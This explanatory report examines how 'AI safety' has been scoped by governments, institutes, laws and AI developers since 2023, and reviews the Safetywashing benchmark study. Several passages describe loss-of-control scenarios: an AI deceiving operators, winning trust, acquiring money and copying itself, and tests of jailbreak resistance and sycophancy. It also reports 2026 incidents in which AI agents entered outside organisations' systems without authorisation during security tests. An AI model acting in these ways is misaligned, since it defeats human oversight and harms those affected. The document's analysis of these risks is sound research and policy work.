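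If the chatbot did make this man worse, the all-harms meaning covers the case. Harris explicitly included threats to individuals and to vulnerable people. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's typology, the harm is probably accidental, although that label fits less well if the developer knew that lonely users were getting worse and changed nothing. The chatbot would then be working as designed, and nobody would be using it maliciously. If millions of people replaced their friends with chatbots, the harm would also be structural.

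Sociotechnical evaluators would ask how anyone could have found the problem. A capability test might miss it, because each of the chatbot's messages could seem kind and harmless by itself. Weidinger and colleagues recommend following people over time to detect such effects, and mention the hypothesis that isolation may appear only after frequent use, and between conversations. A study at the human interaction layer could assign some volunteers to use the chatbot and others not to, then compare their moods over several months. At the systemic layer, researchers could examine whether loneliness rises where companion chatbots become popular.

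A safety engineer would ask how severe the harm is, how often it happens and what the product is for. Severe depression is serious psychological damage, which the baseline includes. Feeling a little flat after an evening of chatting falls below the traditional threshold, and treating it as a safety failure would be vertical creep. The engineer might also accept a small risk in a treatment that helps most patients but reject the same risk in a game.

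The strictest form of the narrow scope excludes the case even if the chatbot runs on the world's most advanced model, because one man's illness is not a catastrophe. A definition that limits only which systems count would include the case if the chatbot ran on that model, but not if the developer switched to a cheaper, less advanced one that had the same effect on him.

### Safety or security?

Suppose instead that a stalker breaks into the man's account and changes the chatbot's instructions so that it torments him. He may become just as ill, but many engineers would call this a security problem. Habli and McDermid explain that engineers have traditionally used "safety" for freedom from accidental harm and "security" for protection from malicious harm.

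The distinction is useful because a defence against accidents may not stop an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives the example of Alice sending a message to Bob. To catch errors caused by noise on the line, Alice can send a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows that something has changed. But a forger can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To catch the forger, Alice needs a code that depends on a key only she and Bob know.

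Safety and security problems often overlap. Weak security can make a system unsafe. Researchers have fooled the vision systems of cars by putting small stickers on traffic signs, and an attacker who did the same could cause a crash that injures people just as an accidental one would. A safety flaw can also help an attacker, for instance when a propagandist exploits a bias that a model already has.

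"Security" is also ambiguous. It can mean protecting an AI system from people, as when a company stops thieves from copying its model, or protecting people from attackers who use AI. The second meaning is closer to "national security" and to the concerns of the British AI Safety Institute when it became the AI Security Institute. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines security as resistance to attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A criminal who gets a chatbot's help with a cyberattack just by asking has not attacked the chatbot, so this definition does not cover the case. The paper's definition of safety does not fit well either, because the harm is deliberate.

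Both sides in the dispute over scope depart from the engineers' distinction. The Ada Lovelace Institute included misuse in AI safety, and the British summit agenda included both misuse and loss of control.

In some languages, one word can mean either safety or security, as with the Chinese 安全 (*anquan*), the German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad*. *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, a Chinese paper on assessing the risks of generative AI, has *anquan* in its title and "safety" in its English abstract. That translation is sensible because the paper treats AI as a source of stress on a whole society and includes the government's capacity to manage it among the things to assess. A short diplomatic text such as the Bletchley Declaration gives a translator much less context. China agreed to the declaration, and a Chinese official who read "AI safety" there as *anquan* could reasonably have taken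 it to include defence against hackers.

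## What have governments and institutes treated as AI safety since 2023?

Government institutes have mostly tested the most advanced models for dangerous misuse and loss of control, even when they defined "AI safety" much more broadly. In 2025 the British and American institutes, and an international network of such institutes, dropped the word "safety" from their names. Lawmakers have dealt with some other harms, such as discrimination by simpler systems, but usually without calling this AI safety.

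### The British institute's first plan

The UK government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) repeated the summit papers' broad definition of AI safety but added the word "understanding", making it the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". The addition suited a body that would mainly do research. The institute was not a regulator, had no say over whether a company released a model, and would not declare any system "safe".

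Officials limited the institute's work to highly capable general-purpose models and specialised systems with "high potential for harm", as they had for the summit. Within those limits, almost any harm could count as a safety problem. Officials listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among a system's "safety-relevant properties", and gave "evaluating bias in AI systems" as an example of a measure that improves safety. Biased advice from a frontier chatbot was therefore a safety problem for the institute, but a simple scoring model that wrongly denied people benefits probably was not, unless officials judged its potential for harm to be high.

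The institute planned four kinds of test:

- how much a model could help an attacker, for instance with cybercrime, disinformation or chemical weapons
- how a model might affect society, through psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias or discrimination
- how well a model's safeguards stood up to people trying to break them
- whether a model had abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

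Officials expected to study some of a model's effects on society after its release, using incident reports and data on how people used it. They promised to build on research by outside bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had criticised the summit's agenda as too narrow.

In February 2024, the trade association techUK (2024) said that testing before a model's release focused on almost the same four areas. The AI Safety Institute also appointed Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its research on societal impacts.

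Its best-known tests were narrower than the plan. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and tried to get round its safeguards. They reported no test for bias. Their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 the following month had a similar focus. These two evaluations show what governments chose to examine when they had early access to an important model, though not everything the institutes were doing.

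### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. In the release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security".

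Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four planned areas of testing. When Rishi Sunak announced the institute in October 2023, he promised it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. But the other three areas concerned attackers, safeguards and loss of control, and so did the published tests of Claude and o1. Kyle may therefore have been roughly right that the work would stay the same, and the renaming seems to have changed the institute's promises more than its testing.

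The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted a warning that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among those who objected. Fortune (2025) likened Kyle's remarks to recent calls to stop being risk-averse about AI.

Officials' examples of the renamed institute's concerns included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study how to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI. These crimes do terrible harm but are not catastrophic risks in the usual sense. An image generator adapted for abuse can also be far less advanced than frontier models, so the strictest form of the narrow scope would exclude it.

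For harms short of catastrophe, the new boundary depended largely on whether someone intended harm. The institute's focus included criminals using a chatbot to write scam emails but not a chatbot giving biased advice to honest users, even if the bias cost people more money than the scams did.

Loss of control does not fit neatly on either side of this boundary, because a model could evade its operators without any criminal or foreign spy being involved. Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, using examples that all involved people misusing AI. But a ministerial statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) dates to the same day cited Bengio's warning that risks might also come "from the models themselves". The government called the institute "critical" to understanding those risks, so loss of control stayed within its remit despite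 the new name.

The renaming also changed the meaning of "security". The founding paper had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attacks such as theft or disruption, and had put both safety and security within the institute's scope. In 2025 officials mostly used the word to mean protecting the public from people who misuse AI.

The institute continued to research some harms that involve no attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers persuasion and emotional dependence as well as weapons and cyberattacks. About a third of the British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. The institute's researchers would therefore still be interested in a case such as a depressed man becoming dependent on a companion chatbot, although ministers would probably not mention such a case when explaining the institute's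 name.

### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's May 2024 strategy planned work "across the spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). This was at least as broad as the British plan, since a biased decision about someone's job or benefits can violate individual rights. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, summarised the institute's principles as saying that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

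The government's outside advisers also took a broad view. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024) describes AI as part of a larger system that combines technical design with effects on society. It draws on statements from experts in several fields, a number of whom called AI a "sociotechnical system".

As in Britain, the joint tests of Claude and o1 were much narrower than these descriptions. In June 2025 the Trump administration replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed as national security for too long. CAISI would evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security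 and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The words "such as" leave the list open, but Lutnick named neither loss of control nor individual rights. It is also unclear what makes a risk "demonstrable". Nobody has demonstrated an AI-assisted biological attack. If Lutnick meant risks that testers can measure, some forms of bias would qualify more easily, such as the unequal error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru found in facial analysis programs. Lutnick probably chose his examples more because the administration considered them matters of national security than because the evidence for them was strong.

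Some of CAISI's new tasks had nothing to do with safety in any sense. Lutnick wanted it to track international competition in AI and protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. It would also search the AI systems of America's adversaries for hidden flaws and signs of "malign foreign influence".

This last task made one kind of bias a concern again. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison. The evaluators tested for political bias because they were worried about foreign influence, not because they thought the models treated anyone unfairly.

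### Summit texts after Bletchley

The organisers of later summits also dropped "safety" from the title. The summits after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley were the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU still gave safety a prominent place. Their *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". This implies that a digital divide between rich and poor countries, for example, is a problem of inclusivity but not necessarily of safety.

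Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer text the next day, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Under the heading "Safety", it calls it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from current and frontier systems. The ministers counted privacy, accountability and transparency among the principles for AI safety and security. This supports the broad scope more clearly than the Bletchley Declaration does, because the declaration listed privacy alongside safety rather than as part of it. Neither Seoul text mentions bias.

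The ministers' specific plans were again about frontier AI. They wanted to identify the point at which its risks would become "severe" without suitable precautions. Their two examples were a model that could give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

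In Paris, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed a joint statement, but the United States and Britain refused, as Business Standard reported. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety. They also referred to "trust and safety", technology companies' usual term for dealing with abusive users and content, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information.

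The two governments that refused to sign the statement had different complaints. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. It renamed its institute three days after the summit ended.

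The New Delhi declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but does not use the words "safe" or "safety". It recommends technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policies. Most of it is about access to AI, skills, scientific research and economic growth. The United States, Britain and China are among the 87 countries listed as supporters, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

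Leaving out "safety" may have helped to win over the Americans, but the declaration was also easy to sign. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) points out that it is non-binding and contains no concrete commitments. The new wording also does not settle which harms matter, since a government could say that a biased system is not "trustworthy" and that one which fails in unfamiliar conditions is not "robust".

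The institutes' network had a similar change of name. Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in 2024 to advance AI safety. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the British institute abbreviates to NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change, and Britain became the network's coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted the omission in its headline.

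In the new name, the members kept the limit to "advanced AI" but replaced the goal of safety with a method. Countries that disagree about whether bias is a safety problem can still agree on how to design a reliable test, though they will have to decide separately what to test for.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a project from the Bletchley summit that Bengio also chaired, kept "safety" in its name. It covers only general-purpose AI, so the benefits scoring model is out of scope regardless of how many people it harms.

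The experts sorted the risks by how they arise. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI, even when each system works as intended. They include job losses and damage to people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

This list of harms is shorter than the one in the January 2025 edition, which had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition has none of those sections, although it still includes biased medical information as an example of unreliability. So the experts, like the institutes, have narrowed the range of harms they concentrate on. But they did not adopt the security agencies' preference for harms that someone causes deliberately, since they also cover harms such as translators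 losing their jobs.

Other researchers still describe the harms of frontier AI more broadly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) counts biased outputs that worsen inequality among the "significant safety risks" of frontier AI, alongside cyberattacks and deceptive content. It also notes that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written with specialised systems in mind. Under these standards, an organisation usually begins by stating what its system is for. A company can do this for a program that sorts job applications, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses and misuses to list. This difference is one reason to have separate rules for the two kinds of system, but it does not imply that only one of them is a safety problem.

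### How laws divide the subject

The EU AI Act's "systemic risk" duties apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, but they cover a broad range of harms, including serious and potentially widespread effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

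A code of practice from July 2025 is more specific. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The developer of a frontier chatbot must therefore always assess whether it could help with biological weapons. Biased advice to millions of Europeans might also pose a systemic risk, but the developer would have to identify that problem first.

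The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems depend on what people use a system for, with no minimum level of capability. The listed uses include hiring, policing, judging creditworthiness, and deciding whether to grant or withdraw public benefits. The benefits scoring model fits the last use almost exactly. Its developer would have to check the data for bias, keep records, and let a human oversee the system. The Act does not cover a formula written entirely by hand, because legislators did not count that as AI.

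Companies do not have to follow most of these rules yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The law's narrower part, the duties for general-purpose models, began to apply first, in August 2025.

The biological design tool may fall outside both sets of rules. It is not general-purpose in the ordinary sense, and designing proteins is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. So the Act regulates a modest statistical model for benefits claims but may not cover a tool that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. People who care only about catastrophic harm and people who want to include every harm both have reason to consider this a gap.

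EU legislators described the AI Act's purpose as protecting "health, safety, fundamental rights" and other values. Because they listed safety and rights separately and regulated threats to both, they did not have to decide whether discrimination is a matter of "AI safety".

California's 2025 law on frontier models is much closer to the strictest form of the narrow scope. For models above a compute threshold, it addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

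The numbers make "catastrophic" easier to apply, but the single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a chatbot wrongly persuaded thousands of people not to claim benefits, they could lose more than a billion dollars in total without the law counting it as a catastrophe.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is among the broadest official documents. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and a second version a year later. It covers AI in general, and the risks it lists include discrimination, leaks of personal data, feeds that show people only what they already believe, help with weapons, and AI that escapes human control. The *anquan* in its Chinese title can also mean security, which may explain why the document also covers attacks on AI systems. The framework is guidance and does not itself impose legal duties.

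The World Internet Conference report on frontier AI used a scope closer to that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The report covered only non-military frontier systems and sorted their risks into five areas. It treated crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing, because they had already caused considerable harm. It described effects on work and education as building up more slowly. Catastrophic and existential risks could have the worst consequences, but according to the report, too little was known about what might trigger them.

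They also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for these risks and found most stronger on institutions than on technical testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so even a government with a very broad definition of safety may have no reliable way to learn when a system has harmed someone.

### Developers' frontier frameworks

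At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. A typical framework defines a threshold for a dangerous capability and the steps the company will take when a model reaches it. For instance, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might have to add stronger safeguards before releasing the model.

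*Whose Safety* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racism, finds that these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination. A company following one of these would have to act if its model gave too much help to someone planning a poisoning, but not if it persistently ranked Black job applicants below equally qualified white ones.

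Silva identifies two partial exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes harm from ordinary use without malicious intent, such as discriminatory outcomes. Both companies could include bias without treating it as an existential risk because they decided that a framework for frontier models should cover more than catastrophes.

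The other frameworks omit bias, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from bias tests in the documents they release with new models. A bad result on one of these tests does not trigger the framework's restrictions the way a dangerous result on a weapons test does.

Developers have also disagreed about borderline harms. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks and said it would address the problem through other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both frameworks cover only severe harm from advanced models, so even people who accept a narrow scope can disagree about what it includes.

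### Proposals from September 2026

On 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee started from people's rights, so its concerns extended beyond frontier systems and intentional harm. It can recommend a law, but only the government is likely to get one through Parliament.

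On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Its title refers to systems more capable than people, the subject of Yampolskiy and Fox's earlier "AI Safety Engineering", but omits the word "safety".

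The table compares the main institutions and texts by the systems and harms they cover. It lists an institution's stated plans where these were broader than its published tests.

| Institution or text | Systems covered | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 plan | Frontier models and specialised systems with high potential for harm | Misuse, loss of control and societal harms, including bias |
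| UK AI Security Institute, since 2025 | Mainly frontier models, plus some tools that criminals use | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control; no focus on bias |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 strategy | Mainly advanced models and systems | Threats to national security, public safety and individual rights |
| CAISI, since 2025 | American and foreign commercial systems | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and foreign influence |
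| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Current and frontier systems | "Full spectrum", with specific plans for severe frontier risks |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | AI in general | Not specified, though it mentions security |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI, especially at the frontier | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses |
| EU "systemic risk" duties | The most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
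| EU "high-risk" rules | Systems with listed uses, however capable | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| California's 2025 law | Foundation models above a compute threshold | Mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* | AI in general | Many types, from discrimination to loss of control |
| Most developers' frontier frameworks | The company's most advanced models | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; NVIDIA and Cohere add discrimination |

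## What are the arguments for a narrow scope?

Supporters of a narrow scope make four main arguments: that other bodies already deal with many of AI's harms, that the most advanced systems pose dangers other systems do not, that a term covering everything cannot guide anyone's work, and that rival states agree more readily about severe shared dangers than about rights. Some of these are reasons to define a research field narrowly, but others are only reasons to keep a meeting's agenda short.

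### Other bodies already handle the other harms

The UK government justified the Bletchley agenda by arguing that existing international bodies were already working on bias, misinformation and mass automation, so a new forum would add most by taking up what they had neglected. In its introduction to the summit, it named four of these bodies: the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries; the Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and experts together; the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states; and the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries' talks on AI.

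Their record since then is mixed. The Council of Europe did the most about bias. In 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed that September. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI use respects equality and the ban on discrimination, and must give people a remedy when AI use violates their rights. But each country can decide how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies, and none has to apply them to national security.

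The OECD included fairness in its AI principles in 2019 and added misinformation when it revised them in 2024. The principles are non-binding recommendations. The Global Partnership on AI, which had a working group on the future of work, merged with the OECD's AI programme in 2024. Both bodies have studied automation, but neither can retrain workers or support people who lose their jobs.

The Hiroshima Process, one of the four bodies, did not fit the British division of labour because it was already working on the summit's own subjects. Two days before the summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It asks them to look for bias and disinformation, but also to check whether their models could copy themselves or help with weapons and cyberattacks.

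Bias was addressed by a treaty, misinformation by voluntary principles, and automation mostly by research. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that AI safety has concentrated on harmful content, manipulation, and threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and has overlooked how AI will affect people's work. National governments have not reliably dealt with these wider risks either. Britain promised to do so at home, but in September 2026 a parliamentary committee was still calling for a comprehensive AI bill. In the United States, *Weaponizing AGI*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argued that politicians and companies had used the promise of AGI to delay rules that would protect workers now. It cited a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in May 2025, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.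 The Senate later removed that provision.

A defender can reply that these gaps are a reason to strengthen the bodies responsible for discrimination and employment. A two-day meeting of AI developers and security officials would be a poor place to design retraining programmes. This is a good defence of the summit's agenda, but it has little bearing on what "AI safety" means, because people can divide up work with a common purpose. Police officers and paramedics do different jobs at a car crash, and both are there for people's safety. The British government evidently saw no conflict between the summit's agenda and a broad definition of AI safety, since it gave one in the same document.

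### Advanced systems are dangerous in a distinctive way

Most of the premises for this argument appear in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a short paper by 25 researchers in the journal Science:

1. Developers cannot fully predict what a more advanced model will be able to do, and their tests may miss its dangerous abilities.
2. Society might be unable to reverse the worst harm that such a model could do.
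3. If the first failure might be irreversible, people cannot rely on learning from failure.

Supporters of a narrow scope argue that the most advanced systems need precautions before anything goes wrong, and they want to reserve the term "AI safety" for work on those precautions.

On the first premise, Bengio and colleagues point out that capabilities can appear without anyone programming them, and people often discover them only after a model's release. A test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because the ability might appear in a slightly different setting or after further training.

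The paper describes two ways people might lose control of AI. In one, developers train a system with rewards that only roughly capture what they want, on data that leaves out many situations. The system ends up pursuing a goal nobody intended. If it is capable enough, it might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do. In the other, which requires no scheming by the AI, companies that pay people to check every AI decision lose business to companies that don't, so more and more of them stop checking.

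The third premise separates these cases from most everyday harms. If a scoring model wrongly stops a woman's benefits and she loses her home, her loss may be permanent, but the agency can still correct the model before it harms anyone else. If an AI system has permanently escaped human control, nobody can correct the next version.

Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to focus on the few most powerful systems and to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from needless bureaucracy. They proposed rules that would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capability levels. They also asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

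The paper gives advanced systems priority, but it doesn't define AI safety narrowly. It lists worsening social injustice among the large-scale risks and includes reducing bias in its research agenda. On present and future harms, it says that "this is not a question of either/or", since the two often have similar causes and solutions.

Critics have called the danger speculative. A week before the summit, the engineer Lionel Tarassenko warned in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation often gives results "no better than random". After the summit, Heloise Stevance, a researcher who applies AI to science, told the university that self-replicating AI was closer to science fiction than to real life. Brent Mittelstadt disputed a different premise, that we do not understand AI and its impacts. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he called this claim "overly bleak",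 given how much research there was on both.

Mittelstadt is right about many existing systems, but research on them can't establish what future models will do. Tarassenko's warning about extrapolation is harder to answer, but if extrapolation is unreliable, optimists can't be confident that future systems will be harmless either.

Events in 2026 made part of the worry much less speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. Advanced agents can therefore already act in ways their developers did not intend and affect organisations that never agreed to take part in a test.

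The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The companies eventually discovered the break-ins, and no agent ended up permanently beyond human control. The developers were testing the agents' hacking ability, so the agents did roughly what the test required, but to the wrong targets. That is a serious failure of containment, but it does not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own. Predicting human extinction from these cases still requires extrapolating a long way, and Tarassenko's warning applies to that extrapolation.

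The incidents are also a problem for the strictest form of the narrow scope. A definition limited to catastrophes would exclude them, although anyone worried about loss of control would want to investigate them thoroughly. A field that takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously has to study smaller failures that might be early signs of larger ones, as airlines do when they investigate near misses.

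### A term that covers everything is no use

One argument for a narrow scope is that people use concepts like "AI safety" to decide what to test, whom to hire and what to fund. If the term covers every harm from every AI system, it excludes almost nothing and can't help with those decisions. Fearnley and Habli similarly warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept "operationally meaningless".

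The journalist Reed Albergotti (2024) argued for a narrow scope in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* by comparing AI safety to the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, make sure every product was safe and cut carbon emissions, which would be too much for any single agency. In his view, the people who stop criminals from making bioweapons probably shouldn't also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures.

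Two people concerned with extreme risks agreed with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making banks' loans fair are different problems that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute advised people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. His advice is sensible, but it supports using the term "AI safety" less, whatever the term covers.

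The comparison with OSHA supports limiting which harms AI safety covers, but not which systems. OSHA deals with ladders as well as chemical plants, and one worker's broken leg is serious enough to concern it. An equivalent agency for AI would investigate the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, a case that the strictest form of the narrow scope leaves out. OSHA can leave discrimination to a separate US agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. So the comparison works only if somebody else handles the excluded harms, and the division-of-labour argument depends on the same condition.

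Albergotti also reported a fear that a term associated with diversity would become politically toxic, and that work on bioweapons would suffer as a result. "Safety" did become an unwelcome word in Washington. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) quoted a former Commerce Department official who warned about the consequences of being "allergic" to it. But it is hard to know how much the broad definition contributed to this. The cuts then planned at NIST would also have affected more than half the staff of a programme that supports American chip-making and has nothing to do with bias.

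### Do safety tests measure safety?

Some experimental evidence suggests that a loose concept of safety causes trouble. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of whom were at the Center for AI Safety, studied benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If a "safety" score goes up whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can train a bigger model and advertise it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

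They began by working out a single score for general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table, B, with one row for each model and one column for each test. They rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is that set of weights, then model i has the score:

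capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Ren and colleagues next compared the capabilities scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability, but 1, 2, 4 and 3 on safety. Two models have ranks that differ by one, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and reversed rankings would give −100%.

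The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that a higher score means a safer model. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that suit human preferences ("alignment") | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
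| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoidance of stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resistance to prompts people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
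| Not simply repeating the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked models' capability. On others, such as the test of weapons knowledge, more capable models did worse.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a term that depends on accuracy. That term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model seems about five times better. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with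 accuracy at 95.5% in chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

These results support a stricter concept of AI safety, but not the one that most supporters of a narrow scope want. Ren and colleagues propose that machine-learning researchers define AI safety as a set of goals that they can measurably separate from general progress in capability. Three of the bias benchmarks they tested meet that standard and two do not. The tests of alignment and of supervising advanced AI, both central to research on loss of control, fail it. This definition would put some bias research in the same field as bioweapons research.

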